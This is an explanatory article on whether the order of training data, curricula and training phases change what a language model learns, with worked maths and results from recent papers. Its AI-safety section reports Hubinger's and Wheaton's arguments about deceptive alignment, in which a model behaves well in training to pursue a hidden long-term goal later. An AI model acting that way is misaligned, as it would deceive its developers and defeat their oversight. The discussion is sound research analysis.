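# Data order, curricula and training phases: whether the same examples produce the same model

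## How a model is trained, and what can be reordered

The order of training data is the sequence in which a learning algorithm works through its examples. This order may affect what a neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image generators, learns, because the network is trained on a small group of examples at a time. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which usually start out random, and the algorithm adjusts them slightly after each group. A person or a random-number generator therefore has to choose the order. Ten examples can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a large language model learns from billions of documents.

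A planned order of training examples is called a curriculum. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) traces the term to work from 1993 onwards in which the examples gradually became harder or more varied, and notes that it has come to mean any strategic ordering. Developers of language models now routinely keep much of their most carefully selected text for the end of training, and safety researchers ask when text about good behavior should be introduced. Both practices raise the more basic question of whether the examples alone determine how the finished model behaves, or whether the course of training also affects it.

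### A single training step

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number for how far these predictions were off. For a text of T tokens, the standard loss that Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, write out comes to

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

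where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for token number t. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.25 it is about 1.39.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

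θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ ∇L(Bₖ; θₖ)

Bₖ is the batch, the group of examples on which the algorithm computes the loss at step k. The learning rate ηₖ sets the size of the step. Because the loss is an average over the batch, an example's position within its batch doesn't matter, apart from rounding errors. An experimenter can change which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most language-model teams use a more elaborate optimizer than the formula above, such as AdamW, which uses running averages of recent gradients, so each update also depends on the batches shortly before it.

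*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full run of this kind. Olmo 3 is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and its smaller version has 7 billion weights. In the longest part of the run, each batch held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. This part covered 5.93 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.4 million steps.

The learning rate changes during training according to a learning-rate schedule. Olmo 3's rate rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup), then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Other teams use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trained Soofi S this way, with 254 steps of warmup, a plateau at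 0.001 until step 794,728, and a decline to a hundredth of that value over the next 198,682 steps. Under either schedule, how far an example moves the weights depends partly on when it arrives, because its gradient is multiplied by the learning rate at that step.

A seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, and the same seed always yields the same choices. A training run uses random choices to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. Changing "the seed" often changes both, so an experimenter studying data order has to control them separately. Ettinger and colleagues did this for a practical purpose when training the larger, 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. They ran one phase twice from the same weights, with a different data-order seed each time, then averaged the two resulting sets of weights.

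### The phases of a language model

Developers train a language model in phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. The table gives Ettinger and colleagues' figures for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Phase | Amount of data | Batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 4.2 million tokens | up to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, then down to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
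| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 million tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 4.2 million tokens | up to 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, then down to 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of answers | 128 pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which the model learns to predict general text. For Olmo 3, this was mostly web pages, with academic papers and code. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses more selected data. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture contained mathematics problems, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses and worked-out chains of reasoning, along with filtered web pages and papers like those used in pretraining. Developers also call this phase annealing when the learning rate falls towards zero during it.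 The long-context extension, which many authors count as part of midtraining, trains the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant through several rounds of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, narrower dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations of good answers. In preference tuning, each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the update makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checker or a second model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

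Newer models follow the same sequence on a larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an open family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in midtraining and 330 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Its developers introduced records of an AI agent at work, formatted as chats, at the start of midtraining instead of saving them for post-training.

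So the borders and sizes of training phases are partly a matter of convention. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of midtraining for SmolLM3, another open model. For Olmo 3, it lists 5.93 trillion and 150 billion. "Late in training" can therefore mean roughly the last third of the general text for one model and the last few percent for another.

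The learning rate can also change between phases. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it fell to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining, rose about sevenfold at the start of midtraining, and then fell to zero. Moving a text between these two phases therefore changes the size of the training steps taken on it, as well as the other texts in its batch.

### What the word "dataset" covers

For a given network design and a given loss, one can write the finished weights as a function of everything that went into the run:

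θ_final = F(D, π, η, A, θ₀)

The dataset D is the collection of training examples, including how many times each is repeated but not their order. The order π specifies which examples share a batch, when each batch comes and where any phases begin. The training history consists of D and π together with the learning-rate schedule η, the optimizer A with its settings, and the starting weights θ₀. If changing only π changes how the trained model behaves, then knowing D is not enough to predict that behavior. Researchers call this sensitivity to the course of training "path dependence".

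D includes repetitions because they are common and deliberate. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared Olmo 3's pretraining text, they dropped the lowest-rated 40 percent of the web pages in each topic and let the best ones appear up to seven times. Two runs that use the same web pages but repeat them different numbers of times therefore have different datasets.

Changing π can also change D. Droste and colleagues assembled a pool of about 23 trillion tokens for the first phase of Soofi S and trained on about 20 trillion of them. A different shuffle would have left out different documents, changing the dataset along with the order. Shuffling documents can also change the contents of the training sequences. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of fixed length, so a new shuffle puts different texts next to each other within a sequence. Unless the developers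 block it, the model predicts the beginning of one document from the end of an unrelated one. A strict test therefore shuffles the sequences after they have been cut.

A developer can reorder training examples without changing them only if they exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on, and a model with different weights writes different answers to the same prompts. Moving a round of reinforcement learning to an earlier point therefore also changes the text the model trains on.

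### Forgetting and replay

In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses abilities or behavior it learned earlier when it trains on something else. Liu and colleagues measure it as the increase in loss on general pretraining text between the start and end of fine-tuning. Replay means mixing earlier training data into a later phase to reduce forgetting.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used replay throughout 1.26 trillion tokens of midtraining, drawing half of the material, by sampling weight, from the earlier pretraining mixture. Olmo 3's long-context phase also included text from midtraining. Replay complicates comparisons because it adds general text or further repetitions to the dataset. Runs with and without replay therefore differ in D as well as in π, unless the experimenter removes the same amount of general text elsewhere.

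### Four kinds of comparison

Experiments on the timing of data hold different things fixed, and many results that people credit to order come from experiments that also changed the amount of data.

In an *order-only comparison*, two runs process the same examples equally often and differ only in their order. For example, two copies of a model might train on the same 10,000 recipes, one with all the soups first and the other with all the soups last. Of the four designs, only this one directly tests whether the dataset determines the result regardless of order. Because even trivial differences between runs lead to slightly different weights, the experimenter repeats each order several times with different starting weights and checks whether the difference between orders exceeds the usual variation between runs. A finding of no difference applies only to the orders tried. Two random shuffles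 both spread the soups evenly over the run, so their agreement is no evidence about a run in which all the soups come last. If the learning rate falls during training, a difference may come from the order of the examples or from the smaller steps taken on the later ones. Distinguishing these causes requires another pair of runs at a constant rate.

Developers more often ask the coarser question of which phase some data should go in, and they test this by *moving the same tokens between phases*. Suppose one model gets a billion tokens of medical textbooks spread thinly over pretraining, and another gets the same billion packed into midtraining. If ordinary web text swaps places with the textbooks, the two datasets are identical and the experiment is a large-scale comparison of order alone. If nothing replaces the textbooks, the phases also change in length. The experiment can show where in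 a given recipe the textbooks help most, but not why, because the textbooks in midtraining came later, but also in higher concentration, under a different learning rate and with less subsequent text to overwrite them. When data moves from pretraining to fine-tuning, the format and the loss may change too, because developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers.

A *later start with less data* arises almost by accident when an experimenter fixes the share of some special text in the mixture and varies when it comes in, while the run ends at the same point. If one model gets 5 percent chess games from the first step and another only from the halfway mark, the second sees half as many games. In one set-up of Liu and colleagues, the run totals 128 billion tokens and code makes up 20 percent of the mixture from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, which gives about 23 billion tokens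 of code. Starting at the midpoint with the same share would give 12.8 billion. Such an experiment shows what a developer loses by waiting under that recipe, which may be all the developer wants to know, but it cannot show whether the loss comes from the timing or from the smaller amount of data. Raising the share in the late run until the totals match removes the difference in amount, but the special text is then more concentrated.

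The last design gives two models *an identical last phase after different earlier data*. One model might be trained on French novels and the other on Russian novels, and then both on the same 10,000 customer-service dialogues. This tests the claim that the final phase determines how a model behaves and erases the effects of earlier data. If the models still differ afterward, the claim is false for the behavior tested. If they don't, the final phase may have erased a difference, or the earlier data may never have produced one. Only testing both models before the final phase can distinguish these explanations. Because the two datasets differ, the design doesn't directly test whether order matters for a fixed dataset.

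*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses this design to compare recipes for midtraining on programming tasks. Each candidate model goes through the same supervised fine-tuning before the evaluation. Such comparisons also need to control for the amount of earlier training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to change what a model believes, one model trained on a total of about 27 million tokens, half from special documents and half from general web text. The control model got no special documents but twice as much web text, so that the totals matched, and both models then went through the same 200,000 examples of instruction tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the additional web text may have made the control model more capable than it would otherwise have been.

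Any of these designs takes less compute if the runs start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Two runs that start from the same checkpoint have identical histories up to that point, so any difference between them must come from later training. In November 2026 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced 1,707 such checkpoints for five small models, partly for this purpose. *K2-Horizon* also released checkpoints from every phase, and trained two pairs of its models on identical batches, which keeps the dataset and order fixed while the network varies. Branching from a checkpoint can only reorder the data that comes after it, so it can't test the effect of the very first examples.

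## Two views of what fixes a model's behavior

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's training history is needed to predict how the finished model behaves. Some think the dataset is enough if the network is large and trains for long enough. Others expect small differences in training to produce models that fit the same data equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### The case for the dataset

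James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) makes the best-known case that the dataset fixes a model's behavior. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker was struck by how similar the results of different runs were. Betker writes that with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Image generators with quite different network designs produced the same images, and so did two different methods of generation, one that refines a whole picture out of noise and one that builds it piece by piece. Betker concluded that architecture, optimizer and other settings affect only how efficiently a model uses computing power to approximate the dataset. On this view, a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

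Betker's post describes experience without giving measurements, and it doesn't discuss data order or training phases. Its statement that "nothing else" determines behavior would rule out an effect of order, but its examples all concern network design and generation method. The claim is also limited to models trained "for long enough", and a language model that passes over most of its text only once may not meet that condition.

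"The data determine behavior" can mean that changing the dataset changes the behavior (the weak reading) or that the dataset is enough to predict the behavior, whatever the order and phases of training (the strong reading). Suppose a learner has to summarize the numbers 0, 0 and 10. If it takes their average, it gets 3.33 in any order. If it starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new number, it ends at 5 when the 10 comes last and at 1.25 when the 10 comes first. Replacing the 10 with a 20 doubles all three results, so the weak reading is true of both methods. The strong reading is true only of the average, because the second method's result also depends on the order.

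Much of the evidence that data matter supports only the weak reading. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that most current methods for making models behave well work by shaping the training data, and that these methods are surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. But the paper also stresses that a dataset may not determine a single solution. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new kinds of input.

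Researchers who study data influence ask the weak question one example at a time, by estimating how the model's behavior would change without that example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) says that traditional work usually assumed, to simplify the analysis, that the order of the data has no effect. The paper argues that this assumption fits modern language models poorly, because they are often trained on each example only once, and it presents a way to estimate an example's influence within a particular run. Influence can also vary between runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025), in *f-INE*, report that under existing methods the same example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next, though some of that instability may come from the methods themselves. Using their own method, which accounts for the randomness of training, they detected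 planted examples that steered the opinions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the data had changed the model's opinions, as the weak reading predicts, but this doesn't establish that the same data would produce the same opinions regardless of order.

### Why order drops out of Bayesian updating

The best theoretical reason for the strong reading comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights θ before any data arrive. Each example then multiplies that probability by a likelihood, the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the example. After n examples, the result is the posterior:

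p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · p(x₂ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, neither does the posterior.

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 percent of the time, and that both possibilities start out equally likely. For a learner that sees heads, heads, tails, the probability that the coin is biased goes from 50 percent to 62, then 72, then 51. For a learner that sees the tails first, it goes from 50 percent to 29, then 39, and ends at exactly the same probability.

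This result requires the examples to be independent of one another once θ is known. It also requires the learner to keep track of every possible θ, whereas gradient training keeps only one set of weights at a time. And it applies to the posterior as a whole, so a perfect Bayesian sampler, which draws a single θ from the posterior, would still produce different models in different runs. The dataset would set the probability of each model, but would fix the model's behavior only if nearly all the probability fell on weights that behave alike.

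A system can also come close to Bayesian predictions and still be sensitive to order. Chlon, Khamis and Sheaib (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, studied examples in a language model's prompt, where no weights change. Models often give different predictions when the same examples appear in another order, which an exact Bayesian learner would not do. Chlon and colleagues show that such a predictor can still be nearly as accurate as a Bayesian one, and calculate how much accuracy it loses by relying on a single order instead of averaging over many. The same could be true of training, where a model with a good average score could still be sensitive to the order of its training data.

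### Whether gradient training approximates a posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared gradient training with Bayesian sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, takes gradient steps on small batches of data.) In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, starting from random weights each time. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns of answers were possible.

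For comparison, they estimated how often each pattern would occur if one drew weights at random instead of training them, and kept only the draws that classified every training image correctly. This amounts to sampling from the posterior, and the order of the images does not affect it. Such draws are far too rare to collect directly, so they used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks.

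The two distributions were close. Patterns that both methods produced accounted for 97.7 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples, and a few dozen patterns made up 90 percent of each. The probabilities of these common patterns typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for photographs of clothing, film reviews and several other optimizers. They concluded that a network's preference for simple solutions that work on new data exists mostly before training begins, and that gradient descent adds comparatively little.

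Mingard and colleagues' own results limit how far this supports the strong reading. With the Adam optimizer, increasing the batch from 32 images to 512 raised the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14. The match was also poor when they randomized 20 percent of the training labels, with the shared patterns covering 99.3 percent of the posterior but only 24.3 percent of what the optimizer found. They think the agreement depends on a few simple solutions being vastly more probable than all others. When no solution is so strongly favored by the data, the details of training have more influence.

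It is hard to know which of these situations language modeling resembles. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment didn't measure behavior on inputs unlike the training data. It also didn't compare planned orders, such as all the even digits before all the odd ones.

A theoretical argument also supports the approximation. With a constant learning rate, gradient descent moves towards a good solution and then bounces around near it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with suitable settings, the bouncing weights approximate samples from a posterior. A process that has settled into such a pattern no longer depends on where it started. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that an exact match would require the noise from small batches to be equally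 strong in every direction and the same everywhere in the space of weights. Real training noise generally doesn't meet these conditions. Language-model developers also lower the learning rate during training, so a run may end before the effects of its early stages have worn off.

### The path-dependence thesis

AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger set out the rival view in a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the degree to which the details of a training run, even small ones, affect how the finished model behaves. Inductive biases are a training process's tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They remained mostly agnostic about how strong path dependence is and wrote the post to encourage experiments.

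If path dependence is high, runs with different seeds should generalize differently, and small changes in the set-up should matter. The resulting models might also fall into distinct clusters instead of varying smoothly. In one hypothetical example, each model answers either "yes" to all five related reasoning questions or "no" to all five.

A circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular computation. Under high path dependence, the circuits a model forms early in training would survive to the end, so a half-trained model would be a good guide to the finished one. Early interventions, such as a few special training examples, could also have lasting effects. If the clusters are stable, an intervention would either fade almost completely or push the model permanently into another cluster.

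Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that all these properties go together, but say they have no proof. The properties would not go together if, for instance, every training run reached the same result and that result was easy to predict from the halfway point. Comparing only different seeds would then suggest low path dependence, while comparing only early and late checkpoints would suggest high path dependence.

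Several proposed mechanisms could make the path training takes matter. Once a network has a feature that handles part of a task, the loss on that part is low, so little gradient remains to build an alternative. A network may also have several stable ways to represent the same subject. And some useful circuits consist of many successive parts that don't help on their own, so gradient training might not find them from every starting point.

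Training order may matter less if later circuits replace earlier ones, or if a task has one correct representation that every run eventually reaches. Networks also have so many weights that training may be able to move easily between solutions that look very different. Hubinger's example of a late replacement is "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm.

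A Bayesian learner can also change solutions late, without any change in the kind of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the choice between a simple solution and a more complex, more accurate one. If the simple solution's loss is higher by a per example and its complexity score lower by b, the logarithm of the odds in its favor after n examples is approximately

b log n − a n

With a = 0.01 and b = 10, the simple solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples, and the accurate one after that. Which is more probable depends on the number of examples, not their order, so a check at 5,000 examples would find the simple solution, which the accurate one later replaces. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks went through a similar change during gradient training, but caution that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights.

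Several commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post objected to asking whether the world has high or low path dependence. One argued that researchers should ask about each training process separately, since some are strongly path-dependent and others probably aren't. Developers might then choose a process partly for this property. The same commenter noted that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs, whereas a single important difference between them is enough to show that the path matters.

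Another commenter offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current network designs. In reply, someone described a small network trained on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then without it. Its boundary between the two classes differed from that of a network that never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter who offered the bet accepted that a deliberate push could have this effect, but didn't count it as path dependence if ordinary random variation almost never produced it. People can therefore agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether to call it path dependence.

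### What follows for AI safety

Path dependence matters for alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. If path dependence is high, developers could examine a model's goals halfway through training, while it is simpler and less capable, and expect the findings to hold for the finished model. They could also correct problems early. If path dependence is low, later training may erase whatever they found or changed.

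Under high path dependence, however, a laboratory that copied another's safe training recipe might have to copy it very exactly, because a small change could lead to a different outcome. Under low path dependence, laboratories with similar methods should get similar results. They could then study which kinds of solution their training tends to produce without tracking every step of the run.

The arguments are most detailed for deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well in training only because doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk from 2022, Hubinger assumes that a deceptive model and a sincerely aligned one behave identically throughout training. If so, no training example distinguishes them, and the inductive biases of the training process determine which one a developer gets.

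Hubinger argues that, under high path dependence, a model acquires proxies early in training, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. As the model learns more about the world, it eventually understands that it is in training and what its developers want. It then knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect, so using this knowledge would improve its performance. Training could replace the proxies with the aim of doing what the developers want, but Hubinger thinks specifying that aim precisely would take many small corrections. Extending the proxies into long-term goals would be a smaller change. A model with such goals would have its own reason to do whatever training rewards, and its performance would improve at once. After that, the proxies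 would no longer affect its score, and gradient descent would stop correcting them.

The outcome would differ if the proxies became accurate before the model understood its own training, because deception would then bring no improvement. Hubinger thinks that order is unlikely for complex goals.

Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case of low path dependence, where the order of learning doesn't matter. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model has to encode the complicated goal its developers intended, so a preference for simplicity favors deception. A preference for fast computation works against deception, because a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the behavior that training rewards. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more and concludes that deception is the default under both high and low path dependence,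 though he leans slightly towards low path dependence.

David Wheaton uses the order of learning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton's essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, lists four things a deceptive model needs: goal-directed behavior, long-term goals, an understanding of the intended goal, and awareness of its situation in training. Wheaton argues that pretraining teaches a model what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits, without giving it long-term goals or situational awareness. Neither of these helps a model deceive without the other, so gradient descent wouldn't reinforce either one alone for its use in deception. When fine-tuning begins, the model already understands the intended goal, and training only has to direct its behavior towards it. Wheaton thinks even a flawed understanding would be enough.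 A model whose goal is its own best idea of what the developers want can't pretend to share their goal while pursuing another, and training will keep correcting its mistakes.

Both Hubinger and Wheaton expect knowledge of the world to come early. Hubinger thinks it is then hard to connect that knowledge to the right goal and easy to turn proxies into long-term goals, while Wheaton thinks the reverse. Wheaton's estimate also assumes extensive pretraining followed by human feedback on varied tasks, including situations in which a model with the wrong goal would give itself away if it weren't deceptive. Neither author tested the proposed sequence in an experiment. If path dependence is low, Wheaton's case is much weaker, since later training could lead to the same model whichever ability came first.

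The order in which a model acquires abilities also differs from the order of its data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe small language models that learned which words tend to follow each other before learning longer sequences and more complex structures. A model can learn simple patterns first because they are easier to learn, even if the text is thoroughly shuffled. Developers can still influence this order by choosing what to introduce in each phase. A model like K2-Horizon, whose midtraining data includes agent records, learns from examples of goal-directed behavior before post-training begins.

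## Why the order of updates changes the result

The result of gradient training generally depends on the order of the examples, unlike that of exact Bayesian updating. Each step changes the weights, and the next gradient is computed at the new weights, so a batch's effect depends on which batches came before it.

### Two steps in either order

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on batch A and one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ₀. Let H_A and H_B be the second derivatives, which measure how fast each gradient changes as the weights move. Each g is a list with one entry per weight, and each H is a table with one entry for every pair of weights.

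The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the learning rate. At the new point, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Adding up the two steps, and doing the same for the opposite order, gives

θ_AB = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + O(η³)

θ_BA = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + O(η³)

O(η³) stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. The parts proportional to η are the same in both orders, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other:

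θ_AB − θ_BA = η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket, or commutator. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves the formula for losses that are smooth enough near the starting point.

In an example with a single weight θ, the two losses are L_A = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and L_B = (3/2)(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients there are −1 for L_A and 3 for L_B, and the second derivatives are 1 and 3.

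- A then B: the step on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient there is 3.3, so the second step ends at 0.1 − 0.33 = −0.23.
- B then A: the step on B moves the weight to −0.3. A's gradient there is −1.3, so the second step ends at −0.3 + 0.13 = −0.17.

The gap is −0.06, and the formula gives the same value, 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06. They match exactly because these losses have constant second derivatives, so the formula leaves out no terms. Both orders move the weight by roughly −0.2, but ending on B leaves it slightly closer to B's minimum.

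Real networks also follow the formula closely when the steps are small. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested it on small image classifiers and found that the measured gap was within about 1 percent of the prediction at learning rates of 0.01 and below. At 0.1, the gap in one network was 12 percent smaller than predicted.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, did the same for seven language models with between 160 million and 7 billion weights. They trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of the whole network. The median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. They also looked for the learning rate at which the two end points differ by a tenth of the distance traveled. It ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. Within one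 model, it could differ more than tenfold between pairs, so no single learning rate is small enough to make order unimportant in general.

### From single steps to whole phases

The two-step gap is small, but a long phase on one kind of data can produce a much larger one. If training continues on A until the weight stops moving, and then on B until it stops again, the weight ends at −1. In the opposite order, it ends at +1. Training on both losses together brings it to −0.5, where their sum is lowest.

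The table shows the final weight for each run. Within each column, every run takes the same number of steps on each loss, so only the order differs. The right-hand column uses ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large.

| Order of the steps | Learning rate 0.1, 50 steps on each loss | Learning rate 0.01, 500 steps on each loss |
|---|---|---|
| All A, then all B | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All B, then all A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
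| Alternating, ending on B | −0.62 | −0.51 |
| Alternating, ending on A | −0.46 | −0.50 |

A lower learning rate almost removes the effect of order when the steps alternate, but it doesn't reduce the effect of phases, because each phase is still long enough to undo the one before.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, describes the order of SGD updates as "irrelevant to the final solution" if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Both losses in the example are convex, so convexity alone does not remove the effect of phases. But the statement fits a run that keeps mixing both kinds of data and lowers its learning rate until it settles at the minimum of the combined loss.

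In the example, further training on both losses together would bring every run back to about −0.5, whatever the earlier order. But a neural network's loss isn't convex and has many low regions. Runs with different orders can reach different regions, and further training on the same mixture may not bring them together. The formula for two small steps can't be used to predict whether it will, which is the question of path dependence.

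### Momentum and AdamW

So far, each step has depended only on the current batch. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, replaces the current gradient with a running average of gradients. With the usual setting of 0.9, each new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new gradient. AdamW keeps a similar average, and it also averages the squared gradients to scale the step for each weight.

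*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these running averages make batch order matter more when the learning rate η is small. Over a short window of steps, an early gradient has more time to act than a late one. In a window of 16 AdamW steps, the first gradient has had 0.815 of its full effect by the end, and the last has had 0.100. Under plain gradient descent, both would have had their full effect. With AdamW, the terms proportional to η therefore no longer cancel when two batches swap places, so the gap between the two results shrinks in proportion to η instead of η².

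For the two losses from before, using momentum with a running average that starts at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, A then B ends at −0.011 and B then A at −0.047, a gap of about 0.035. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap is 0.0036, roughly a tenth as large. For plain gradient descent, the same change shrinks the gap a hundredfold, from −0.06 to −0.0006. The gap also has the opposite sign with momentum. A then B ends closer to A's lowest point because A's gradient acts over two steps and B's over only one.

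To measure this in a language model, Sweeney trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, for a while and saved its weights along with the optimizer's running averages. From there, Sweeney replayed the same 16 batches in many orders at several learning rates η and recorded the variance of the results. The variance should grow with η² if the gap between orders is proportional to η, and with η⁴ if the gap is proportional to η². The measured exponents were 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for plain SGD. Halving the learning rate would therefore reduce the variance about sixteenfold with SGD, but only about fourfold with momentum.

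A control experiment supports the explanation, because the scaling returned to that of plain SGD when Sweeney lengthened the optimizer's memory proportionally as the learning rate fell. The precise exponents come from one model and one pair of text sources. In a broader test, Sweeney prepared the model separately at each learning rate and found an exponent of 1.20 for AdamW. Sweeney attributes this result mainly to differences in the prepared states.

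Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, study the same mechanism by tracing the effect of one batch. They compare two AdamW runs that differ in a single gradient and then process identical batches. A difference stored only in the running averages doesn't immediately affect the model's loss, but its effect appears at the next update and can grow for several steps, even if it eventually dies away.

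These results concern short windows, and the effect may not last. With momentum at 0.9 and unchanging gradients, a batch reaches more than 90 percent of its full effect within 22 steps. Momentum alone would then change the relative weight of only the last few dozen batches of a run. In practice, gradients change, AdamW's average of squared gradients usually covers many more steps, and the learning-rate schedule and weight decay affect how much early and late batches count.

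Sweeney estimates how the effects of many windows could add up. If the developer reshuffles the data for each window, the effects partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of windows. If every window has the same kind of order and the effects survive later training, the total can grow in proportion to the number of windows. The estimate relies on simplifying assumptions, and Sweeney did not test it over a full training run.

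### How often one shuffle misleads

Random variation between shuffles matters most when a developer compares two similar training recipes. Sweeney fine-tuned adapters for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Sweeney trained each mixture 25 times with different shuffles, for 512 AdamW steps per run, and measured the loss on a fixed set of held-out text. A developer with only one run per mixture would see one of the 625 possible pairs. The last column shows how many of those pairs ranked the two mixtures in the opposite order from the average over all runs.

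| Learning rate | Average difference in loss | Standard deviation between shuffles | Pairs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% |

The differences in loss are tiny. A difference of 0.0016 means one model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.16 percent higher, in relative terms, on a typical token. The test compared two mixtures chosen to perform almost equally well, so its error rates don't apply to comparisons where one recipe is clearly better.

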